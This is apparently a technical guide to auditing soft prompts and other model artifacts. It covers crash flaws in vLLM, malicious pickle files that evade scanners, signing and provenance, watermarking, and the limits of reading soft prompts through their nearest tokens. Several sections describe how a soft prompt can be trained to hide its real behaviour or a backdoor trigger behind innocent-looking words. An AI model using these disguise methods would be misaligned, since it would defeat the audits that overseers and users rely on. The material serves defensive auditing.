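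The official fix for CVE-2025-62164, in vLLM 0.11.1, only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so a malformed tensor could still crash the server of anyone who turned them back on (GitHub, *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, 2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check.

A later version, 0.20.2rc0, reopened the gap, and 0.26.0 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) explains that the check was a single switch for the whole process. Each request turned it on, loaded a tensor and then restored the earlier setting, which could switch the check off while another request was still loading and let that request's tensor escape it. The flaw has a severity of 6.3. Operators who need prompt embeddings should use 0.26.0 or later. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* still advises enabling them only for trusted users, since a tensor of the wrong shape may crash the program.

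The vulnerable code already had pickle's restricted mode on. That mode limits which functions a file can call, but it can't ensure the numbers are safe for the code that uses them. Switching to safetensors helps, because the format stores only full grids of numbers. But the file's maker could still save positions and values as two ordinary tensors, and a script that combined them into a sparse tensor without checking them would have the same problem.

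### Malicious files on hubs, and how often scanners miss them

Confirmed malicious models are a small share of the models on public hubs. Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (about 1 in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (about 1 in 900). The searches used different detectors, and either may have missed some malicious models.

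Many more models have warnings. Nguyen and colleagues collected 16,977 models that one security database had flagged by January 2026. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and the flagged model that appeared most often in public code was one of Hugging Face's own test files. But people seem to use flagged models despite the warnings, since 22.1% of them appeared in code on GitHub, across 5,040 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the recurring ways projects used these models and found no sign that developers checked a model's origin or cleaned the file first.

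Most scanners for pickle files check the functions that a file imports against lists of permitted or dangerous ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes such lists as inherently incomplete. Many Python packages contain functions that can run code, and a scanner's developers are unlikely to know them all.

Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 popular models that they assumed were harmless and 3,000 models to which they had added malicious instructions.

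| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Compares imports with a list | 0% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Compares imports with a list | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | Compares imports with a list and traces data through the file | 100% | 94.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Allows only listed functions during loading | 68.0% | 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records what it does | 89.4% | 0% |

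Pradhan and colleagues designed the files to evade scanners, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary malware. But the two weakest tools also did badly on an older published attack. PickleScan caught seven of that attack's 57 files and ModelScan caught none, while ModelTracer caught 45 and the other two tools caught all 57.

In this test, the restricted mode missed files of just one kind, which work only if the user has first installed a tampered package. It caught 39 of the 1,000 files of that kind and all 2,000 of the others. Refusing to install packages from an artifact's repository would therefore have stopped every attack the mode missed.

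Fickling has missed no malicious files, but it also flags almost every harmless one, so refusing all pickle files would be about as useful and take less work. ModelTracer has the best balance between catching malicious files and avoiding false alarms, but it has to load the file, so it should be run on an isolated machine.

The hubs' own scanners have similar gaps. Hugging Face runs five, and all of them missed an uploaded example of the attack that uses a tampered package. One of the five caught the other two kinds of attack. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners. Pradhan and colleagues found none for model files on GitHub or on ModelScope, another model hub, so the lack of a warning on either site is not evidence that a file is safe.

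### The procedure

A cautious recipient can open a soft prompt in seven steps.

1. Copy the tensor file to an isolated machine or container that has no network access and holds no passwords or private data. Record the file's hash, so that later tests use the same file.
2. Refuse formats that can run code. This rules out pickle files, which often end in .pt, .pth or .bin, as well as any scripts. Check the contents as well as the file name, since the ninth byte of a safetensors file must be an opening brace. If only a pickle version exists, ask the maker for a safetensors copy. An auditor who has to proceed without one should use an up-to-date PyTorch in restricted mode and stop at any error.
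3. Scan the file. Investigate any alarm, but give little weight to a clean result.
4. Parse the header without loading the tensors. A few lines of code can read the first 8 bytes, check that the stated length is reasonable and read that much JSON. Reading JSON does not in itself run code. The header of a soft prompt should be short, so one of several megabytes needs an explanation.
5. Compare the tensor names, shape, number type and size with what the base model and the maker's description require. A soft prompt normally needs one tensor, with a row for each virtual token and *d* columns.
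6. Load the numbers and reject any tensor that is sparse or contains NaN or infinity. With a pickle file, check for sparseness before doing anything else to the tensor, because the write outside memory in vLLM happened during conversion. A single NaN can ruin the model's whole output, since any sum that includes NaN is also NaN.
7. Copy the values into a new safetensors file without the maker's free text, and use only this copy from then on. If the copy uses a different number type, repeat the check for infinities, because the 16-bit type F16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504.

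The last step can also remove data that the maker never meant to share. When someone saves a slice of a larger tensor, PyTorch stores the whole tensor. In an example from its documentation, a file that appears to contain five values contains 999. Copying only the visible values omits the rest.

### A worked header

Suppose the advertised artifact is a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens for a base model with *d* = 4,096, at 16 bits per number. Its header should look something like this, though the tensor's name is only illustrative and depends on the training software:

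```
{"prompt_embeddings":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[20,4096],"data_offsets":[0,163840]}}
```

The shape gives 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. At two bytes each, they take 163,840 bytes, which matches the offsets. The header is 81 bytes, so the whole file should be 8 + 81 + 163,840 = 163,929 bytes, plus any spaces the software added to pad the header.

Now suppose the shape is [20, 5120] and the offsets are [0, 204800]. These figures agree, since 20 × 5,120 × 2 = 204,800, so the file is valid. But each vector has 1,024 more numbers than the base model accepts, so the maker must have trained the prompt for a different model. The audit should stop here. Trimming the vectors to fit would create a new prompt that nobody has trained or tested.

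The audit should also stop if the shape is [20, 4096] but the offsets are [0, 327680]. Either the number type is wrong or the file contains 163,840 more bytes than the shape requires.

A matching header does not prove that you have the right base model. Many models have *d* = 4,096, and the mismatched soft prompts that Wang and colleagues tested also had vectors of the right length.

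## Checking who made the artifact and from what

A valid header does not identify the file's maker or training data. A publisher who posts a soft prompt with a name and description makes three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unaltered | Its hash matches one from a trusted source | The file was harmful before anyone hashed it |
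| This party made it | A signature shows who vouches for the file; a watermark or training records can help show who trained it | The signer copied someone else's work |
| This text describes it | Tests of behaviour, or a repeat of the training | The publisher signed a false description |

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single number in a soft prompt changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a download matches the hash the maker published, the files are identical. The maker's hash has to come from somewhere an attacker could not also change, because an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can also replace a hash on the same page.

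A *digital signature* deals with that problem. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. However, anyone can create a key pair, so the recipient also needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, can tie the signature to an online account through a short-lived certificate, so the maker doesn't have to keep a long-lived key that someone could steal. The recipient then specifies which account should have signed.

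Even a valid signature from a known person doesn't prove that they trained the file. The signature is usually a separate file, so a thief can discard the maker's signature and add their own.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that makers also sign statements about how they produced a model and how it scored on tests. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that the statement is true. If it turns out to be false, recipients can stop trusting the signer, but that does little to deter an anonymous uploader who can open another account. A signed artifact can still contain a backdoor, and CoSAI warns that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

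Recipients should check the signature on the original download before copying the values into a clean file. The copy has a different hash even if every number is the same, so the maker's signature does not cover it.

### Who signs, and whether soft prompts are included

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format for signing AI models. The signer lists every file in a bundle with its hash, then signs the list. A soft prompt's bundle should include its settings and description, because otherwise an attacker could change the name of the base model without altering the vectors.

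The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing format, worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

These efforts focus on whole models, but the format accepts files of any type and size, so a publisher can already use it for a soft prompt. CoSAI's paper doesn't mention soft prompts, though it says the same approach could cover other artifacts, such as datasets and agents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists signing and reproducible builds among the defences against malicious adapters.

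CoSAI also describes a more advanced stage of signing, in which a derived model's signature links to the signature of the model it came from. This would be especially useful for soft prompts because it would tie the vectors to one exact copy of the base model. Signed records of training data are less developed, and Maruseac and colleagues described them as future work in June 2025.

### Bills of materials

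A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an SBOM for AI should contain. Its 13 entries for models include the producer, version, hash, licence and a description covering the model's lineage (the earlier models it came from).

A soft prompt could fit this scheme, since the hash entry covers "other model related artifacts" and the base model could go under lineage. But the scheme has no specific entry for a soft prompt or its insertion point, so publishers would have to put that information under general headings, where software may not look for it.

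An SBOM helps mainly when something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model or dataset, a company can search its records for every artifact that depends on it. Listing components doesn't test them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes the G7 document as calling an SBOM for AI "not sufficient" on its own. The SBOM's author may also be someone other than the artifact's producer, with only second-hand knowledge of the training. The 2026 update to the minimum elements for ordinary software, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), adds component hashes and the SBOM author's signature, which make it easier to match the list to a file and see who wrote the list.

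Even lists of dependencies made in good faith are often incomplete. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the models and datasets behind four well-documented language models. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the models' developers didn't know about. The agent read only official public documents, so the true number is probably higher. A soft prompt may have few direct dependencies, but it inherits all those of its base model, and its training examples may come from yet another model.

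### What a publisher should supply

An auditor needs more detail than a typical model page provides.

| What to supply | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Base model: exact revision, hash of the weights, tokenizer and number format | The length of the vectors is not enough to identify the model |
| Source text, if there is one | An auditor can recompute a KV cache from it or compare a compiled skill with the written version. For a trained soft prompt, it shows what the maker intended, not what the vectors do |
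| Training data, or a description of its origin, size and mix of labels | Lopsided data can produce shortcuts, and confidential records can leak. A description cannot rule out a few poisoned examples |
| Training code, including the loss function | An extra term in the loss can add behaviour that the training data would not reveal |
| Settings, such as the number of virtual tokens, learning rate and training steps | An auditor needs them to rebuild the artifact. They also show whether the maker ran many passes over few examples, which increases the privacy risk |
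| Random seed | It determines any random starting vectors and the order of the examples. Without it, an honest rebuild can produce quite different numbers |
| Insertion point and, for adapters and steering vectors, strength | The same numbers can have a different effect before the user's text than after it, or at a higher strength |
| Evaluation results, with the test data and the base model's score without the artifact | The auditor can try to reproduce them. A large gap suggests the wrong base model, the wrong settings or a false claim |

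Even with all of this, a rebuilt soft prompt may not have the same hash as the original, because different hardware and software versions round numbers differently. An auditor should therefore compare what the two prompts do.

If the publisher can supply only one item, it should be the base model's exact version. *Audit Before You Merge* requires adapters to match their stated base model and to change its weights by more than a trivial amount. Two of four candidate adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed this audit. Including such adapters in merging experiments inflated measured interference by about 10 percentage points.

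A maker who can't share confidential data can publish a hash of the dataset. If an auditor later gets access under a contract, the hash will show whether it is the same dataset. But this doesn't prove that the maker used it for training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to prove that too:

1. The trainer publishes cryptographic commitments to the training examples and the starting weights. These fix both in advance without revealing the examples.
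2. A shared seed determines which examples go into each batch, or the trainer proves that hidden examples belong to the committed dataset.
3. For each training step, the trainer produces a proof that the update follows from the batch and the previous weights, within an agreed margin for approximation.
4. Software combines these into one short proof, which the recipient checks.

The method covers small sets of trainable weights, such as LoRA matrices. It could let a recipient verify that an artifact was made from the stated data, but the proof would be just as valid if that data were poisoned.

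### SWAP, a watermark for soft prompts

If the records are missing or two parties claim the same artifact, it may help to check for a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that the maker trains into the artifact and can later look for in a suspected copy. Checking some watermarks requires access to the file. For example, *SEAL* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) places a secret fixed matrix between the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter during training. The owner can later use the secret matrix to support a claim of ownership.

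*SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) watermarks soft prompts so that the owner can detect them through an online service, without access to the file. The method is for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of written class names. Whoever runs a CLIP classifier can add any names to that list. The owner picks some irrelevant names, by default "Target 1" to "Target 4", and trains the prompt to score them in a secret order.

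Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus

λ Σ max(0, ε − (*z*ᵢ₊₁ − *z*ᵢ)),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of the name in position *i* of the secret order. The penalty disappears once each name scores at least ε above the one before it. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and λ to 1. All four names normally score below the correct answer, so the watermark leaves the classification unchanged.

To test a suspected copy, the verifier submits 100 pictures and, for each one, ranks the four names by the probabilities the service returns. The verifier then adds up how many places each name is from its position in the secret order. This total is the distance, and swapping two neighbouring names gives a distance of 2. The service appears to use the protected prompt if the average distance is significantly below 0.5 at the 1% level.

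Yang and colleagues ran this test on three datasets with three ways of training the prompt. Watermarked prompts produced the secret order on 99.4% to almost 100% of pictures, and independently trained prompts did so on 1.4% to 7.1%. Four names have 24 possible orders, so a random order would match about 4.2% of the time. The test was correct in all nine combinations of dataset and training method, but nine are too few to establish a very low false positive rate.

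Comparing the behaviour of two prompts without a watermark worked much worse. Yang and colleagues trained soft prompts on separate samples from the same dataset, and three existing comparison methods all wrongly identified them as copies, because similar data had led to similar behaviour. This is a serious problem for ownership claims, since competitors often train on similar data.

The watermark also survived several attempts to remove or obscure it. When the thief added random noise to all the scores except the highest, the secret order still appeared on 86% to 89% of pictures, enough to pass the test. When the thief trained in a second watermark, the original was still detectable at least 99% of the time, but the second also worked on 97% to 99% of pictures. Both parties could then claim the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest registering it and its watermark with a trusted third party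 that records the date, which settles the dispute only if the real maker registers first.

The evidence that the watermark can withstand a thief who knows the secret names is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues tried to remove the watermark by training against the penalty above, and it remained almost perfect. But the penalty is flat at zero wherever the scores already have the required gaps, so this attack had almost no gradient to follow. Training the names into a different order would be a harder test.

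SWAP also needs a service that accepts new class names and returns their probabilities, so it would not work with one that returns only the best label. The results do not carry over directly to soft prompts for models that write text. Makers who use watermarks should tell auditors, who might otherwise mistake the watermark for a backdoor. Some watermarks are backdoors, since they make the model misclassify any picture containing the owner's trigger.

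### Tracing an adapter from a service's outputs

An owner who never added a watermark may still be able to recognize a stolen adapter. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, assume that the auditor knows which public base model a service uses and can run a copy. The auditor sends the same inputs to the service and the copy, then subtracts the copy's output scores from the service's. The differences reflect the adapter, and the auditor summarizes them in a signature using measures such as their size and spread. A classifier then decides whether two signatures come from the same adapter.

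The test was strict in that the classifier had to distinguish copies of an adapter from independently trained adapters with the same task, base model, rank and position in the model. On five services new to it, the classifier scored a matching pair higher than a non-matching pair 94% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 95% of true matches, it wrongly matched 10% of non-matching pairs. At that rate, comparing a stolen adapter with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 100 false matches, so a match justifies little more than further investigation.

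The test conditions were also favourable, since all five services ran in the laboratory, used BERT, a text-understanding model from 2018, and returned full output scores. In related tests that tried to infer the type and rank of an adapter, accuracy fell to chance when the service returned only labels. The auditor also needs the right base model, and Yao, Liang and colleagues could not reliably detect when they had the wrong one. Kim and Lee's *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* found a similar limit across 182 model variants, where one probability per output token was enough to screen for descendants of a known model but not to identify which descendant a service was running.

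The order of the training examples may provide stronger evidence. Language models tend to remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to examples that the owner's model saw later. If the owner shuffled the examples at random, an independent model's probabilities could match that order only by chance, and the owner can calculate exactly how likely such a match is, whatever the data contain. According to *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), the test works even after further training or merging, and with only part of the training order.

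Kuditipudi and colleagues traced whole models, including more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo. The test may be weaker for a soft prompt, which has far fewer numbers that could retain a trace of the training order. It fails if a competitor trains on the same data in the same published order. Makers who want to keep the test usable can give the seed and training order to auditors in confidence and publish only a dated hash of them.

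## Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

If the maker's records are missing or unconvincing, an auditor has to look for evidence in the vectors. The simplest way to read them is *nearest-token projection*, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it. This takes seconds and needs only the base model's embedding table. The resulting words can be clues, but a soft prompt can have effects that an auditor couldn't guess from the words, and the maker can choose in advance which words appear.

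### How the projection works

There are three common ways to measure closeness. If *p* is a vector from the soft prompt and *e* is a token's embedding, an auditor can choose the token with

- the largest dot product, *p* · *e*, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results;
- the largest cosine similarity, *p* · *e* / (‖*p*‖ ‖*e*‖), which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths; or
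- the smallest distance, ‖*p* − *e*‖.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the learned vector is (0.9, 0.3) and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token's embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| (2, 2) | 2.4 | 0.89 | 2.02 |

The vector is nearest to the token at (1, 0) by both cosine similarity and distance. The dot product favours long embeddings, so it ranks (2, 2) first. Distance can give the wrong token when the learned vector is long. If the vector were ten times as long, at (9, 3), it would be closest to (2, 2), though its cosine similarities would stay the same. The three measures are guaranteed to agree only if all token embeddings have the same length.

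Reading the vector as (1, 0) discards the difference between them, (−0.1, 0.3). Suppose a later part of the model responds only when the second number is above 0.2. The learned vector produces that response and the token does not, so the behaviour depends entirely on what the projection discards.

The same distance also means different things in different models. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) reports average token embedding lengths from 1.03 to 80.7 across six language models. Some models multiply each row of the embedding table by a constant before the first layer. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the constant is about 50. If a soft prompt enters after that step, comparing it with the stored rows gives the wrong distances, though the cosine similarities are still correct.

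### What the neighbours can reveal

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the five tokens nearest to each virtual token in their soft prompts. These five usually had closely related meanings, unlike the tokens nearest to random vectors. They concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations. When they initialized a virtual token with the name of a class, that name was often still among its nearest neighbours after training.

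The name may have survived because it helps with the task, or just because the vector hardly moved. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It describes soft prompts for finding objects in images, in which every virtual token started as the embedding of a space character. The nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point even though the prompt had learned the task. When the researchers withheld the object's name, the nearest neighbours were pieces of images, which the model also represents as vectors, so an auditor who searched only the vocabulary would have missed them.

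Sometimes the nearest words are mostly noise. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained prompts of up to 100 virtual tokens to make a small T5 model answer yes-or-no questions. The nearest tokens were largely Romanian words and word fragments, with "yes" scattered among them. The "yes" plausibly reflects the task, but an auditor could not have worked out the task from the other tokens. Patel and colleagues also report that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest tokens eliminates all of the performance improvement the soft prompt gave.

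Ramati, Gottesman and Geva point out in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* that projection also reads each vector separately, although the model processes them together.

### A maker can choose the words

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can perform one task while its nearest tokens spell out a text about something else. They trained each prompt to minimize

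task loss + γ × distance to a chosen text.

The distance is the squared distance between the soft prompt and the embeddings of the chosen text, divided by the number of tokens. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ keeps the prompt close to the text but worsens task performance. Khashabi and colleagues found that γ = 0.01 generally worked well.

They tested GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification datasets. The 62 chosen texts had nothing to do with these tasks; 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For comparison, they also trained prompts of the same lengths without the distance term. The table shows averages over all 62 texts and three training runs for each, with projection by dot product.

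| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC | Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

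The relative loss of accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.3%. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest tokens exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated films, but its nearest tokens formed a line of code for keeping a number within limits.

Imperfect matches sometimes revealed the task. In several of the film-rating prompts, one word of the chosen text had turned into "terrible", which is one of the dataset's labels. A word that doesn't fit is therefore worth investigating. But a prompt's maker can remove such clues with little loss of accuracy. One prompt with a stray "terrible" had an accuracy of 53.6%, while a version that matched its text perfectly had 51.2%.

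The disguise worked less well on very short prompts. The overlap was below 60% with four tokens but nearly perfect with 14 or more. The disguise reduced accuracy less on larger models. The relative loss on SST-2 was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion).

Khashabi and colleagues also tied prompts to accurate descriptions of their tasks. The average relative loss in accuracy was 1.6% with these descriptions and 1.4% with unrelated texts. If the words had contributed much to the prompts' performance, the accurate descriptions should have done better.

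These experiments used old, small models and simple classification tasks, and the researchers set out to produce misleading prompts. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary training produces them. But an auditor has to allow for a dishonest maker, who could use the same method by adding one term to the loss. Khashabi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that sells a prompt for ranking résumés. The prompt discriminates against a minority even though its nearest words describe a fair ranking, and a customer who tries it on a few résumés might not notice.

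### Why a close match leaves room for other behaviour

Projection divides the whole embedding space into regions, one per token, and every vector in a region gets the same reading.

Khashabi and colleagues proved that each region contains infinitely many vectors under any proper measure of distance. Let *D* be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding. Any vector less than *D*/2 from the token is more than *D*/2 from every other token, because otherwise the two tokens would be less than *D* apart. Every such vector therefore reads as that token.

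The proof doesn't cover the dot product, which is not a distance. Under the dot product, a token with a short embedding may not be the closest to any vector. But if a token is the closest to some vector, it is also the closest to every longer vector in the same direction, so its region is again infinite.

The proof doesn't show whether the vectors in one region can make a model do very different things. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested this with three models that generate, detect or classify images. They trained 4,800 embeddings to represent 40 visual concepts. Each embedding started from an ordinary word and had to stay within a set distance of that word during training.

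Performance stopped improving at a limit of *D*/2, where the nearest token is still the original word. Embeddings that started from unrelated words did about as well as those that started from the concept's own name. In one case, the nearest word was "cat" and the image generator drew a vase. Each embedding stood for a single word in the prompt, so in these models one token is enough to hide a concept behind an unrelated word.

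### SoftSkill: accurate words that explain only part of the behaviour

A projection can also mislead when nobody has tried to disguise anything. *SoftSkill* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026), the method that Jiang and Wang built on, turns a written skill into a soft prompt. It starts with the embeddings of the skill's own tokens, *p*₀, and trains a change Δ to add to them, so the finished prompt is *p*₀ + Δ.

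Tao and colleagues analysed in detail one such soft prompt, made for the household tasks of ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-4B as the base model. The written skill was 2,806 tokens long, so the prompt had 2,806 virtual tokens. They trained it on 294 decisions from a stronger model's successful attempts, and the number of test games that the base model won rose from 44 to 91 out of 134.

Training hardly moved the vectors. Their average cosine similarity to the starting vectors was 0.994 (an angle of about six degrees), and the norm of the overall change was 0.109 times that of *p*₀. Every virtual token kept the same nearest vocabulary token, by both cosine similarity and distance. Projection therefore gives the original skill text both before and after training, and doesn't reveal that the model now wins twice as many games.

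Tao and colleagues then altered the vectors to find out what was responsible for the improvement.

| Vectors given to the model | Games won, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 44 |
| Trained vectors | 91 |
| Starting vectors plus half the learned change | 87 |
| Starting vectors plus a random change of equal size | 49 |
| Trained vectors, each replaced by its nearest token | 44 |

Replacing every vector with its nearest token is called *snapping*. Snapping rebuilt the starting prompt exactly, so the snapped prompt won the same 44 games. The whole improvement was in the part of the vectors that snapping discards. The randomly changed prompt won 49 games, which shows that merely disturbing the vectors is not enough. That result was not due to an unlucky choice, because Tao and colleagues had tried three random changes on 16 games and used the best one for the full test.

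An auditor could not have inspected just a small part of the prompt instead, because the change was spread across many positions and directions. The 10% of positions that moved most accounted for only 19% of the total squared change, and the strongest single direction accounted for 3.9%.

To find out where the model uses the change, Tao and colleagues ran it with both the starting and the trained prompt, then replaced the trained prompt's activations at selected layers with those from the starting prompt. This experiment used different software, and in it the model won 48 games with the starting prompt and 94 with the trained one. Replacing the activations in the first eight of the 32 layers cut the 94 wins to 38. Replacing them in the next eight cut the wins to 66, and in the last eight only to 90.

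The model therefore uses the learned change mostly in the early layers. But the difference between the two sets of activations was larger in the last layers than in the first. An auditor who looked for the layer where a soft prompt changes the activations most could easily pick one where the change has little effect on behaviour. The early layers are not always the right place to look either, because Trabucco and colleagues found that their embeddings acted mainly on the final layers of the text encoder. The SoftSkill result comes from one prompt on one task.

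Tao and colleagues suggest keeping the written skill with the soft prompt to record its origin and help human auditors, but they warn against treating it as a complete explanation. In the ALFWorld case, someone who approved the skill by reading it would have approved the version that won 44 games. An auditor can still subtract the text's embeddings from the soft prompt to measure the learned change, and can run the text alone for comparison.

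### Soft prompts that are far from any text

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) report in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. They argue that comparing soft prompts directly with text may therefore be misleading, and that unreadable prompts could let someone manipulate a deployed model. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes the same finding by calling soft prompts "out of distribution" compared with the vocabulary's embeddings.

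Kielian and colleagues trained adapters that turn recorded speech into soft tokens, a related kind of vector that a language model receives in place of text. The cosine similarity between these soft tokens and their nearest vocabulary token was only 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for real tokens held out for comparison. The soft tokens' vector lengths were close to a normal token's in some models and about 12.8 times as great in another. An auditor who checked only vector length might therefore mistake some of them for ordinary text.

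A similarity of around 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. If a model with *d* = 4,096 had 128,256 tokens whose embeddings pointed in random directions, a random vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.07 to the nearest one. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, so an auditor should find the chance level by projecting random vectors onto the model's own vocabulary. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a project page, describes a soft prompt trained to make answers concise whose nearest tokens were unrelated words, all with similarities of about 0.09. Such a list probably means nothing, even if one of the words looks suspicious.

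This is consistent with the SoftSkill result, because a soft prompt's position depends on how its maker trained it. Tao and colleagues started from text and made small changes. A random start or larger training steps can leave the vectors far from any token. Some SoftSkill prompts for other tasks also moved further, with average similarities to the starting vectors as low as 0.75, but the decoded text still matched the source for five of six tasks.

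An auditor should therefore report the similarities along with the words. If the similarities are near 1, the words are probably the text that training started from or that the maker tied the prompt to. If they are near the chance level, the auditor should ignore the words.

### The test: snap, rerun and compare

The SoftSkill experiment suggests a test that an auditor can run on any soft prompt with access to the base model.

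1. Find the nearest token to each vector by cosine similarity and by distance. Record the similarity and the size of the remainder, which is the difference between the vector and the token's embedding.
2. Make a snapped copy of the prompt by replacing each vector with its nearest token's embedding. Use the embeddings themselves, because a tokenizer may split the written words into different tokens.
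3. Run the model on the same inputs with the original prompt, with the snapped copy and with no prompt. Turn off random sampling, so that chance does not produce different answers.
4. Add random changes of the same size as the remainder to the snapped copy, and run the model again. Repeat this with several random changes.
5. Compare the outputs for each input separately.

Two prompts with the same total score can still behave differently. Tao and colleagues trained a second version of the ALFWorld prompt that also won 91 of the 134 games, but the two versions had different results in 26 games. Comparing the scores that the model gives to every possible next token is even more sensitive. Patel and colleagues propose this as one of three measures for checking whether projected words are faithful to a prompt. The other two are the distance between the vectors and the tokens, and the difference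 in task performance.

If the original and the snapped copy behave differently, the prompt has effects that the words don't account for. If random changes of equal size have much less effect, the part lost in snapping probably contains something learned in training. The test doesn't show whether that part is harmful. In the ALFWorld case, its effect was 47 extra wins, which the maker wanted. For a prompt far from any text, a difference is almost certain, so finding one adds little information.

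Finding no difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. The test inputs may not include a backdoor's trigger. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 134 has about a 1.3% chance of including it. A malicious maker could also choose a text that makes the model perform the advertised task well, so that the original and the snapped copy behave the same except when the trigger is present. The prompt may also have no effect at all, which is why the auditor needs the run with no prompt.

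Even if the words account for everything in the test, the auditor may not understand them. Patel and colleagues tested prompts made entirely of ordinary tokens on film reviews, and such prompts reached 81% accuracy. One of them was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". Snapping would leave it unchanged, and nobody could guess its purpose from the words.

### Training a prompt to be readable

Patel and colleagues say that a readable prompt must be both *faithful*, meaning that its words account for what the prompt does, and *scrutable*, meaning that a person can understand them. The disguised prompts in *Prompt Waywardness* project to clear sentences that are not faithful. The "Media Widget" prompt is faithful, because its tokens are the whole prompt, but it is not scrutable.

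They tried to get both with two existing methods for finding prompts made of real tokens. The first, PEZ, trains continuous vectors but calculates each update using their nearest tokens. On the yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was 38%, the same as with no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt reached 62%.

The second method, RLPrompt, trains a network to write prompts and rewards it when the prompts work. Patel and colleagues added a reward for low *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Normal English has lower perplexity than a random string of words. The table shows results for five-token prompts that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

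| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy, with some weight on low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

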